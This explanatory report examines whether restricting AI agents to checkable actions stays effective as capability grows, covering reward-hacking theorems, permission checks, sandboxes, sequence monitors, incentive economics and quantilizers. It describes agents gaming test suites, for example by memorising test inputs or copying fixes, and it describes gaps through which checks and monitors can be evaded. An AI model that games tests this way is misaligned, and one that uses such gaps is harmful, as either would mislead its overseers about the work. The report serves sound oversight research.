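# Restricting AI agents to actions that can be checked, and whether this holds as capability grows

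## What it means to restrict an agent to checkable actions

Developers can keep an AI system within bounds by restricting it to checkable actions, which means narrowing what it may write or do until a reward function, a program or a person can judge all of it. The idea draws on computer security, where engineers have long limited what each program can reach, and on research into how machine-learning systems exploit flaws in the scores used to train them. It matters most for AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps by running commands, editing files or calling other software. Most agents today run on a large language model, a neural network trained on text to produce text. The method may not keep working as agents improve, because a limit that makes every action of a weak agent easy to judge may leave a stronger agent with actions that only look easy to judge.

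### A coding agent with one folder

Suppose a company's billing program charges some customers twice in months with 31 days. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The agent can read code and run commands, but it may edit only files in the `billing` folder. When it finishes, its score is the share of tests that pass in a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the code and compare the results with expected ones.

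An agent's *action space* is everything it can do at a given point, such as writing text or making a tool call. A tool call is a request to run a command, change a file or use another program. A *policy* is a rule that determines which action, or mix of actions, the agent takes in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and training adjusts its policy to make highly rewarded actions more likely. The *policy set* contains every policy the agent could end up following under its limits. If the folder limit is enforced, no policy in the set edits a file outside that folder.

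The developer wants correct charges and no damage to anything else. A score for exactly that would be the *true reward*. Nobody can compute it, so the share of passing tests serves as the *proxy reward*. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy through behaviour that is poor by the true reward. The billing agent could write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, without fixing the bug. Real agents do much the same. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 30 programming tasks, describes a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a lookup table of memorised test inputs.

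A *checker* is anything that judges an action or output, such as a reward function, a test suite, a proof verifier, a permission rule or a person. Its *specification* is the written rule or property that it tests, which may differ from what people want. A *sound* checker never passes something that violates its specification, though it may reject things that comply. Even a sound checker can pass a harmful action if its specification allows it. For example, a program that rejects every change to a file outside `billing` can still pass a change inside `billing` that deletes all the invoices.

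Restricting an agent to checkable actions means allowing it to take only actions whose relevant effects a given checker can observe and judge correctly using an acceptable amount of resources. These actions form the *checkable set*.

### Where a restriction can act

Developers can build the restriction into the training objective, so that the agent gains nothing from actions the reward cannot assess. For the billing agent, the reward might subtract points for edits outside the folder. This discourages such edits, but the agent can still make them. The restriction also covers only what the reward measures. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team trained coding agents on tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For each task, the team took a real bug fix, restored the code to its state before the fix, and rewarded the agent if its version passed the tests. Such a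 reward depends only on the final state of the code, so a copied fix that passes earns the same reward as one the agent worked out itself. In 4.32% of one model's attempts, the agent retrieved an existing solution; 72.34% of those attempts passed, compared with 59.99% of all attempts. The association is weak (a correlation of 0.054) and does not prove that copying caused the success.

A restriction can also limit the form of the output. The developer may accept only a patch (a list of changed lines) to files in `billing`, a choice from a short menu, or code with a proof that a program can verify. A fixed form lets the checker parse the output but doesn't ensure that the output is correct. A well-formed patch can fix the bug, hide it or add another. A proof gives more assurance because it shows that the code meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong or incomplete.

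The last place is just before each tool call, where a *permission check* tests the proposed action and allows it, blocks it or asks a person. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a real version of the one-folder limit. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that permission rules are applied before a command runs, based on the command's text and, in one mode, on a separate classifier's safety assessment. While the command runs, the operating system enforces a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses it can reach, regardless of its text. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the working directory but can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold login credentials.

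A check that reads only a command's text can miss a change in what the command does, even when the billing agent isn't trying to evade the check. Suppose the rules allow the command that runs the tests, and the agent has just edited a setup script that this command executes. The command now has a different effect, although its text hasn't changed. The sandbox would contain some of that effect, but it would not stop a bad change inside the folder.

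Gaps like these matter because unwanted behaviour that a check suppresses in one place can return in a place the check does not cover. This report calls that *displacement*. For example, if a penalty stops the agent from editing the tests, training may favour code that treats the test inputs as special cases.

### When an action is checkable

An action is checkable only if the checker has access to its relevant effects. This condition can fail because the facts that make an action wrong may not be available to either the agent or the checker. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) introduces a benchmark of such cases, in which a call is well formed, fits the user's request and may be within the user's rights, but still breaks one of the organisation's rules. For example, the billing agent might open a copy of the customer database that the legal department froze last week.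 The checker can't detect this violation from the call alone, however carefully it reads it, because it also needs to know about the freeze. The paper proposes a program called Sentinel to supply such facts. Sentinel keeps a graph of the organisation's state, applies the proposed action to a copy of the graph, and tests the result against seven rules. Its checks are reliable only if the graph is accurate and complete.

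Judging the actions also has to be fast enough to keep up with the agent. A developer can review a ten-line patch in a few minutes but cannot read everything an agent writes in a week, and as Zhao and colleagues point out, oversight then depends on the test suite alone. Asking a person to approve every command leads to approval fatigue, which *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists among the known usability problems of permission systems.

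The hardest condition to meet is that the judgement stays right when an optimiser searches for its errors. An optimiser is any process that selects for high scores, whether training or an agent's own repeated attempts. Suppose a test suite wrongly passes one broken patch in a thousand, and an agent keeps submitting different broken patches until one passes. If the errors are independent, the agent will succeed within *n* tries with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% after 1,000 tries and more than 99% after 5,000. The suite is as accurate as before, but its error rate on ordinary patches no longer describes the patches it receives. An agent that can read the tests and write a patch that exploits a gap in them needs far fewer tries.

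*The Verification Horizon*, a paper by Qwen researchers, names a similar set of three properties: scalability, faithfulness and robustness. It argues that most existing checkers have two of them. Tests can be run at scale and are fairly hard to game, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. Language models acting as judges can also be run at scale and capture more of the user's intent, but a stronger model learns to exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust but can't keep up with the volume. This judgement comes from practice in coding, and checkers in other fields may have different strengths and weaknesses. Faithfulness is also a broader requirement than observability, since a checker can observe every effect and still apply a rule that reflects only part of what people want.

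### One action and a sequence of actions

So far the checker has evaluated one action at a time, which can miss harm that several actions cause together. Suppose the billing agent reads a few customer records to reproduce the bug, copies them into a test file in `billing`, and publishes the folder to a public repository, as the developer asked. A rule might reasonably allow each step, but together the steps put customers' data on the internet.

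*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) calls a violation *local* if the proposed call and its arguments reveal it, and *cumulative* if a monitor can recognise it only by relating the call to earlier events. The paper proposes a monitor that records what each step touched and where each file came from, then returns a verdict of allowed, violation, or, if the record is incomplete, unknown. The third verdict is useful because a monitor with only the first two would have to guess. The paper claims no formal guarantee for unfamiliar tools, unrecorded side effects, or ambiguous policies.

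Some rules cannot be checked even with the full history of a single run. Suppose the company requires that the agent's patch not depend on which customer reported the bug. One run alone cannot satisfy or break this rule, so checking it requires comparing two runs that differ only in the customer. Computer scientists call a rule that constrains sets of runs a hyperproperty. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) considers one class of hyperproperties, in which an agent breaks a rule about purpose through a pair of runs that each comply. It proves that a monitor detects none of these violations if it examines runs one by one and never raises a false alarm on a compliant run.

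Checking sequences of actions also takes more work than checking single actions. With 20 possible calls at each step, an agent can take about ten trillion different ten-step sequences. A monitor has to judge only the sequence the agent takes, but whoever writes the rules has to anticipate the rest. Long-running agents have made this a practical concern. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused internal access to one such model after seeing failures that its evaluations had missed, and added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring limited access.

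### Strengthening the checker or narrowing the agent

When an agent can do things its checker cannot judge, developers can either improve the checker or restrict the agent to actions the checker can judge. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, compare these options to widening a spotlight and keeping the agent inside it. The Qwen Team favors improving the checker and holds that no fixed reward function stays effective as capability grows, so developers must keep rebuilding it. Restricting the agent could avoid this repeated rebuilding. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential that nobody issued to it, however well it reasons, so the protection should hold for more capable agents as well.

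That argument is hard to fault for the credential itself, but it is much less clear how far it extends, because an agent without the credential may reach the same result through access it still has. Farquhar and colleagues observe that the real world usually offers very many ways to do something, which makes it hard to construct a safe set of actions. A more capable agent finds more of those ways.

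Even when narrowing works, it can rule out useful actions. Let *R* be the true reward and *P* the proxy. The best policy in a smaller set can never score higher on *R* than the best policy in a larger set that contains the smaller one, and it will often score lower. For example, if the cause of the billing bug is in a date library outside the folder, the agent can only write a workaround, and the payroll program keeps the same fault. But training pushes towards high *P* rather than high *R*, so the narrowed agent can do better work than the unrestricted one if *P* tracks *R* inside the smaller set and departs from it outside. Narrowing helps overall when the damage it prevents from optimizing a bad proxy outweighs the value of the useful actions it removes.

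That trade-off is difficult to measure. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that software's estimate of the authority a task needs can be too narrow or too broad. A restriction may also block many attacks simply because it blocks many actions of all kinds. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that developers should judge a restriction by its false denials, its delays and the burden on users as well as by the attacks it prevents, but adds that the field has no agreed criteria for doing so.

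### Origins

The narrowing approach is the older of the two. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives eight design principles for guarding stored information against unauthorised use (reprinted in Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*). One is *least privilege*: a program should hold only the access its present task needs. This limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. Another, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. A third, fail-safe defaults, denies access unless a rule grants it. A mistake in a rule that grants access tends to block something and get noticed, while a mistake in a rule that forbids access lets something through unnoticed. Claude Code's default setting departs from this third principle. If its sandbox cannot start, it shows a warning and runs commands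 without one, unless an administrator changes the setting.

For decades, organisations applied least privilege to job roles because nobody could reissue a person's access for every task. An agent's tasks arrive as text, so software can at least try to set new permissions for each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for such task-specific permissions, with a scope that adjusts as the task evolves.

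*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) shaped much of the vocabulary for what goes wrong in training. Its main example is an office-cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its objective covers only the cleaning (a negative side effect). When rewarded for seeing no mess, the robot closes its eyes (reward hacking). Its owners can't inspect every room after every pass, so they face the problem of *scalable oversight*, which is how to supervise a system when a full judgement takes too much time or effort to make often. The paper predicted that reward hacking would become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex, based on a few examples and arguments that included an analogy with bugs, which multiply as programs grow.

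### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Researchers can now test parts of that prediction, though no single method covers the whole question of whether a restricted set of actions stays checkable as the agent improves. They can prove when optimising a partial measure must go wrong and which properties of a program no checker can decide, but only for agents and checkers that meet the proofs' assumptions. Training experiments can test whether a narrower objective changes what an agent learns, usually in small settings where the experimenters already know the right answer. Tests of automatic checkers measure how often a test suite, a proof verifier or a permission rule passes what it should reject, but only for the attacks included in the test. To find out whether checkers fail more often as capability grows, researchers have to run weaker and stronger agents against the same checker.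 Only records of agents in use show how people behave around the limits, including what they approve without reading and what they switch off when work is slow.

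## Theorems and economic models of optimising a partial measure

A proof can settle whether an agent could ever raise its proxy score while doing worse by the true reward, provided the policies available to the agent are specified exactly. If the agent can freely adjust the probabilities of its actions, any proxy that ranks policies even slightly differently from the true reward allows this kind of reward hacking, but if it has only a few policies to choose from, some imperfect proxies do not. Economists had earlier studied a similar problem among employees, and their models help explain which work gets neglected.

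### Hackable and unhackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. A policy's value under a reward function is the total reward it collects on average, usually with later rewards counted for less. Write J_R(π) for the value of policy π under the true reward *R*, and J_P(π) for its value under the proxy *P*. The two rewards are *hackable* on a policy set if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

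J_P(π) < J_P(π′) and J_R(π) > J_R(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the rewards are *unhackable*. One such pair makes them hackable, no matter how small the loss is or how unlikely the agent is to make that move.

Some proxies are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. An *equivalent* proxy ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, so it omits nothing that affects the ranking. A *trivial* proxy gives every policy the same value, so optimising it achieves nothing. A designer would like a proxy between these two, which may give equal value to policies that the true reward ranks differently but never reverses their order.

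Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which gives it eight policies if it makes no random choices. Each room is worth 1 to the owner, so the true rewards are [1, 1, 1]. The proxy [1, 1, 0] omits the kitchen and is unhackable, because the kitchen is worth no more than either room the proxy counts. The proxy [1, 0, 0] counts only the attic and is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (1 against 0) but is worth less to the owner (1 against 2).

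A proxy that ignores differences in importance can also be hackable. If the rooms' true values are [1, 1.5, 2], a proxy of [1, 1, 1] is unhackable, since any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom above the kitchen alone, although together they are worth 2.5.

As a rough rule, a proxy may omit details if together they matter less than any single detail it includes. Skalse and colleagues found no simple test that avoids comparing sets of rooms directly. The number of pairs of policies to compare grows from 28 with three rooms to about 550 billion with 20. The comparison also requires the true rewards, which the designer usually cannot write down.

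### Why random choices make almost every proxy hackable

The main theorem rests on a simple fact about how rewards add up. Let F^π(s, a) be the discounted visit count: the expected number of times that policy π takes action *a* in state *s*, with a visit *t* steps ahead counted as γᵗ for some γ between 0 and 1. The policy's value is

J_R(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F^π(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

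The reward function supplies fixed weights, and the policy affects the total only through the visit counts. Value is therefore linear in those counts.

Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues states that if a policy set contains an *open set*, any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on that policy set must be equivalent on it. Roughly, containing an open set means that the agent can start from some policy, shift its action probabilities slightly in any direction, and still be following a policy in the set. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, but nothing about how actions change the environment.

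The proxy [1, 1, 0] is no longer safe if the cleaning robot can choose the probability of cleaning each room. With the eight fixed policies, the robot had to give up a whole room to gain a whole room, but now it can reduce cleaning in a room the proxy ignores by more than it increases cleaning in a room the proxy counts. For example, if all three probabilities start at 0.5, the robot can raise the attic's to 0.6 and lower the kitchen's to 0.3. Its proxy value then rises from 1.0 to 1.1, while its true value falls from 1.5 to 1.4.

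Policies with equal true value lie on a flat surface in the space of visit counts, and so do policies with equal proxy value. If the two surfaces cross, there is a wedge between them where the proxy rises and the true reward falls, and any open set of policies includes some in this wedge. The wedge disappears only if the surfaces coincide and both rewards increase in the same direction, which makes the rewards equivalent.

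Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies even if the set contains only policies whose value is within some margin of the best, however small the margin. It also applies to nearly deterministic policies, such as those that take one preferred action 99% of the time and explore otherwise.

The theorem is less conclusive for a large language model. There are far more possible texts than adjustable values in the network, so the policies the network can represent contain no open set. Skalse and colleagues only partly characterise infinite sets of this kind, giving one example that allows a useful unhackable proxy and one that doesn't. Even so, the same reversal arises wherever training can move the network in a direction that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

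Skalse and colleagues argue that if the policy set is unrestricted, a reward that covers only one narrow task, such as fixing a billing bug, will always be hackable with respect to the broader values it leaves out. They conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting the possible policies, limiting the optimisation, or not optimising a reward at all.

### What a finite set of policies allows

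Theorem 2 gives some support to the first of those options. For any true reward and almost any finite set of policies, there is another reward that is non-trivial, unhackable and not equivalent to the true one. The proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative, which eventually reverses every ranking. Since there are only finitely many pairs of policies, there is a first point at which one policy stops being strictly better than another. At that point the two are tied and no ranking has yet reversed, so the reward there has the required properties.

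The path must avoid trivial rewards, which requires a condition missing from the original theorem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If a robot can only clean the attic or do nothing, the visit counts of its two policies lie on a line. Any reward ranks the two policies correctly, ranks them in reverse or ties them, so a path from the correct ranking to the reverse must pass through a tie, which is a trivial reward. The paper treats this as a minor correction, since most policy sets of practical interest meet the condition.

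A more serious limit is that Theorem 2 shows that a safe proxy exists, not that the designer's own proxy is safe. The proxy [1, 0, 0] was hackable on a set of just eight policies. The proof also starts from the true reward, so it gives no method for finding a safe proxy without knowing that reward. Designers also can't freely choose which distinctions between policies to drop. In an environment with two states, two actions and four non-random policies, Skalse and colleagues found that any reward that values three of the policies equally must give the fourth the same value.

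Narrowing the policy set further can make a particular proxy safe. In this report's own extension of the cleaning example, the true rewards are still [1, 1, 1] and the hackable proxy is still [1, 0, 0], but the robot may clean at most one room.

| Policy | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom | 0 | 1 |
| Clean the kitchen | 0 | 1 |

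The proxy now ranks the attic above everything else, and nothing else has a higher true value than the attic, so the pair has become unhackable. But the best achievable true value has fallen from 3 to 1.

That is a large sacrifice for what the limit achieves here. Without the limit, every policy that maximises the proxy cleans the attic, and possibly other rooms, so its true value is between 1 and 3. With the limit, the proxy-maximising policy has a true value of exactly 1. The limit ensures that true value never falls as the proxy score rises, but it doesn't improve the final result, even in the worst case.

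The guarantee is also easy to lose. Suppose the robot can also toss a coin, cleaning the attic on heads and nothing on tails. Switching from cleaning the bedroom to this policy raises the proxy value from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true value from 1 to 0.5, so the pair is hackable again.

A new skill can have the same effect. Suppose a better robot can clean the bedroom and kitchen in one pass, and the software that enforces the limit counts passes instead of rooms. Cleaning both rooms scores 0 and is worth 2, while cleaning the attic still scores 1 and is worth 1. A skill that combined the attic and the bedroom would have been harmless, because it would score at least as high as every policy worth less. Whether the limit still works as capability grows therefore depends on which actions become possible, and on whether the limit is defined by an action's effects (rooms cleaned) or only by its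 form (passes made).

### When the agent's predictions are wrong

The results so far assume that only the reward is faulty. An agent that plans ahead also uses a world model, which predicts the outcome of each action, and the model may be wrong even if the reward is right. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a world model *exploitable* if one policy is better than another according to the model but worse in reality.

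For example, suppose the robot has the correct reward and can either clean the bedroom or go to the kitchen and then the attic. Cleaning the bedroom is worth 1. The robot's world model predicts that the kitchen door is open, which would make the second plan worth 2. But the door is locked, so the robot would wait outside all day and the second plan is worth 0.

The paper proves a counterpart of Theorem 1 for world models. If the policy set contains an open set, every non-trivial world model whose ranking of policies differs at all from the true ranking is exploitable. The original proof doesn't carry over because value is linear in the reward but not in the model's probabilities. The new proof uses the fact that value is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities, and the reward hacking result follows as a special case.

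Theorem 2 has no such counterpart. The paper describes a task with three policies, where one earns the full reward at every step, one never earns anything, and the third falls between them whatever happens in the environment. Every world model ranks these policies in the same order, so no safe model can rank them differently. This case is harmless because the planner cannot get the order wrong, but it shows that a finite list of policies, even with the non-collinearity condition, does not guarantee that a useful simplified world model exists. The paper leaves open which tasks would allow one.

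It does find a guarantee of another kind, which limits how far ahead the agent plans. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest difference between the model's and the real environment's probabilities for any event one step ahead. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), measures how far ahead rewards still count, and is 10 steps when γ is 0.9. No two policies can be reversed by more than ε, measured both in the model and in reality, if the effective horizon is at most

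H(ε, δ) = ½ [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ].

When ε is 1, the most the agent can earn in one step, the safe horizon is 11 steps if the model's probabilities are off by at most 0.01, and 101 steps if they are off by at most 0.0001. Planning about nine times as far therefore requires a model a hundred times as accurate.

This bound holds for every policy set, so it doesn't depend on a list of allowed actions. Shortening the horizon is itself a restriction, and MONA, the method from Farquhar and colleagues, applies a similar restriction during training. An agent restricted this way gives up plans whose benefits come late.

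### Resources drawn from what the proxy omits

If a proxy is hackable, a loss is possible, but hackability does not show where it will occur. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) traces the loss to what the proxy leaves out. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, and the person's utility rises with each one, but limited resources prevent all the attributes from being high at once. The agent's proxy covers only some of these attributes, and the agent changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as possible.

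If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher. This happens even if the proxy doesn't penalise the omitted attributes, because they use resources that could raise the score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends online content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can total at most 100, a limit that represents finite attention and screen space. The proxy includes revenue and engagement quality but omits diversity and well-being. The table uses these formulas with illustrative starting values and assumes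 no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Part of the way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the true utility rise together, because revenue started unusually low. Anyone who compared the proxy with what the designers want at that stage would find it working well. Further optimisation takes resources from diversity and well-being, and the system ends up worse than it began.

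The paper's main theorem is stronger. It gives a condition under which optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a closed and bounded set. Skalse and colleagues describe this as a world with decreasing marginal utility and increasing opportunity cost.

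Two small cases illustrate the condition. In both, attributes *x* and *y* share a budget of 10, and the proxy counts only *x*. If utility is *x* + *y*, moving units from *y* to *x* keeps it at 10 however low *y* goes, so the condition fails and optimisation does no harm. If utility is instead −2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ, each further loss of *y* lowers utility more than the last. An even split gives a utility of about −0.06, but utility falls to about −1,024 if the agent can push *y* down to −10, and to about −1 million if it can push *y* to −20.

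An agent that can further reduce the attributes the proxy omits can therefore do more damage with the same proxy. Greater capability could let an agent do this, although the model contains no measure of capability.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue that their results support limiting an agent's side effects and letting people revise the proxy as the work proceeds. Suppose the recommender must leave diversity at 5 and well-being at 7. It then gets its highest proxy score by raising revenue from 1 to about 3.6 and letting engagement fall from 5 to about 3.6. This gives a true utility of 19.2, up from 18 at the start and close to the maximum of 20. But the limit does not solve the measurement problem. Enforcing it requires a checker that can observe community well-being, which the designers left out of the proxy because it was extremely hard to measure.

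### Pay for measured work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied the same diversion of resources among employees to explain why employers so often pay fixed wages when they could pay for results. Part of their answer is that a bonus directs a worker's attention as well as encouraging effort. Critics of teacher bonuses tied to pupils' test scores, for example, argued that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

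In their factory example, neglect shifts from one unmeasured part of the job to another. Paying workers per item can increase volume at the expense of quality. If the employer then monitors quality too, workers may keep up both by mistreating the machines they share, whose condition nobody measures.

In the formal model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and the employer pays a wage that rises in a straight line with measured output. Suppose there are two tasks, and the employer can measure only the first. An extra unit of effort on the first task is worth B₁ to the employer and an extra unit on the second is worth B₂. Effort on one task also makes effort on the other more tiring, so each extra unit on the first leads the worker to cut the second by *k* units. If measurement is free of error, the best bonus per unit of measured effort is

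bonus = B₁ − k·B₂.

The formula subtracts the value of the unmeasured work that the bonus drives out. If both tasks are worth 1, the best bonus is 0.4 rather than 1 when *k* is 0.6, and zero when *k* is 1. If the second task is worth 2 and *k* is 0.6, the employer should deduct 0.2 for each unit of measured effort. When the tasks help each other, *k* is negative and the best bonus is higher than B₁. If the worker dislikes risk, measurement error moves the best bonus closer to zero.

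This formula requires the worker to put some effort into both tasks even though only one brings a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work enough to do some of it without extra pay.

In the most extreme result, a builder renovates a house for an owner who can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful. The builder will work eight hours a day for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how those hours are divided. For illustration, let the value of a day's work be the hours spent on care multiplied by the hours spent on speed. On a fixed wage, the owner can ask for four hours of each and get a value of 16. If the owner offers any bonus for speed, however small, the builder gains by moving every hour to speed, and the value falls to zero. A larger bonus might produce a ten-hour day, but the value would still be zero because the builder would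 spend no time on care.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best in this case even if the builder is indifferent to risk. The result depends on strong conditions. The two kinds of work must draw on the same pool of attention, the unmeasured work must be essential, and the builder must be willing to do some work without a bonus. If careless work still had some value, a bonus might be worthwhile.

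An employer can also limit what else the worker does. Suppose the builder has a side business that earns a little money for each hour spent on it. On a fixed wage, the builder spends all eight hours on the side business and none on the house. If the owner offers a speed bonus large enough to compete with the side business, the builder spends all eight hours on speed, and the value is still zero. If the owner instead bans the side business and pays a fixed wage, the owner can again ask for four hours on speed and four on the other part of the job, and the value returns to 16.

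In this example, a limit on outside tasks succeeds where no bonus can. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude more generally that constraints can substitute for incentives, and that employers should restrict outside activities most where performance on the job is hardest to measure. They would give a salesperson on commission more freedom during office hours than an official on a fixed wage. The owner still has to detect the side business, but that may be far easier than measuring care.

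Withdrawing a tool from an AI agent works in a similar way, because the developer only has to verify that the agent cannot use the tool. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes specifying rewards for AI as closely related to this kind of problem, in which one party sets incentives for another whose actions it observes imperfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice on dividing work may also apply to AI agents. They recommend putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with strong incentives only in the first. A developer could likewise optimise one agent strongly on tasks that a program can check, and give the rest to an agent optimised less strongly.

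Some evidence supports the economic theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of electronics firms by Anderson and Schmittlein, in which the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales staff instead of using independent representatives. However, that evidence concerns people choosing how to spend their time, and a fixed wage works in the model because the worker already does something useful without a bonus. In AI training, a reward that never changes is trivial in the sense defined above and gives training nothing to improve, so an AI agent has to get its acceptable default behaviour from somewhere else.

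### Limiting how hard the agent selects

One possible source is a *base distribution*, a spread of actions that people already trust, such as those human experts take in the same situation. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this idea to design an agent called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the design with the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. An ordinary optimiser would take the action with the highest expected profit. A quantilizer ranks the actions in the base distribution by expected profit and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, choosing each action in proportion to its original probability.

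The safety guarantee takes only a few lines to derive. Let b(a) be the probability of action *a* in the base distribution. Let c(a) be its true cost, which nobody needs to know but which must never be negative. The quantilizer discards the lower-ranked actions and scales up the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1. Its probability p(a) of choosing any action is therefore at most b(a)/q. It follows that

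Σ p(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ [b(a)/q]·c(a) = (1/q) × (expected cost under the base distribution).

Sampling from the top fraction *q* multiplies the expected cost by at most 1/q, however badly the proxy describes what people want.

Suppose one in 10,000 of a trusted trader's orders causes a crash costing $1 million and the others cost nothing, so the expected cost is $100 per order. Assume also that the orders' profit scores are normally distributed. The table shows the average score of the selected orders, in standard deviations above the trader's own average, and the worst case for harm.

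| Fraction *q* | Average proxy score | Highest possible chance of a crash | Highest possible expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the trader) | 0 | 0.01% | $100 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1% | $1,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1% | $10,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10% | $100,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 100% | $1 million |

Moving from the top tenth to the top thousandth roughly doubles the gain in proxy score and makes the guarantee a hundred times weaker. In the last row, the guarantee is useless because it allows for a crash on every order. The worst case occurs when the orders that cause crashes also have the highest profit scores. If crashes are unrelated to the profit score, their probability stays at 0.01% in every row.

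Taylor also proved that quantilization is the best available choice if one knows only that the base policy has a bounded expected cost, as a comment on the forum post *explained simply quantilizers* puts it. The unknown cost might all fall on a single action, so guarding against every such case means capping each action's probability at b(a)/q. Quantilization gets the highest proxy score under that cap by giving the top-ranked actions as much probability as it allows before moving down the ranking.

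The guarantee weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes each step of a task separately. Each step can multiply the probability of a given action by up to 1/*q*, so *n* steps can multiply the probability of a given sequence by up to (1/*q*)ⁿ, which is 10 billion for ten steps with *q* at 0.1. This matters for harms that arise only from a combination of steps, as when the billing agent copies customer records into a test file and then publishes the folder. Ranking whole sequences and sampling once from the top tenth keeps the factor at 10, but the developer then needs a trusted distribution over complete sequences.

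A quantilizer never takes an action that has zero probability in its base distribution. If the base stays fixed, a more capable agent can rank the same actions more accurately but cannot introduce new ones, and the bound still holds. The drawback is that the agent cannot discover a method that is absent from its trusted examples. If developers replace the base with the behaviour of a newer and stronger model, they have to establish again how much harm that behaviour causes on average.

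The same forum comment points out that training from human feedback commonly includes a related penalty for drifting from a starting policy. This penalty limits the average drift but doesn't cap the probability of each action, so the 1/q bound doesn't directly apply to it.

### Possible losses and likely losses

Most of these results describe the worst case, which may be far from what an agent is likely to do. The cleaning robot's hackable proxy [1, 0, 0] reverses the ranking of only one of the 28 pairs of non-random policies. Even an almost perfect proxy is hackable once the robot can randomise. With the proxy [1, 1, 0.9], the robot can raise the attic's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 and lower the kitchen's from 0.5 to 0.395. This raises its proxy value slightly and lowers its true value from 1.5 to 1.495. But the policy with the highest score on this proxy cleans all three rooms, which is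 what the owner wants.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition also treats a policy with a low proxy score and a high true value as seriously as the reverse. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so the possibility of a policy that does this is no cause for concern. They are more concerned about simple policies with low proxy scores and high true value. An agent might follow one early in training, and people might come to trust the proxy before further optimisation moved the agent away from that policy.

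Worst-case bounds on planning can also be loose. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares its bound with four small examples in which no policy can be worth more than 10. In the two exploitable examples, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the bound allowed 8.79 and 8.52. The bound is tight only in that some other pair of environments reaches it.

The worst case is still worth taking seriously. Skalse and colleagues chose a strict definition because researchers poorly understand the path optimisation takes, and better optimisation sometimes changes behaviour abruptly. In one experiment they describe, a simulated running robot discovered a way of cartwheeling that beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. They also cite Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

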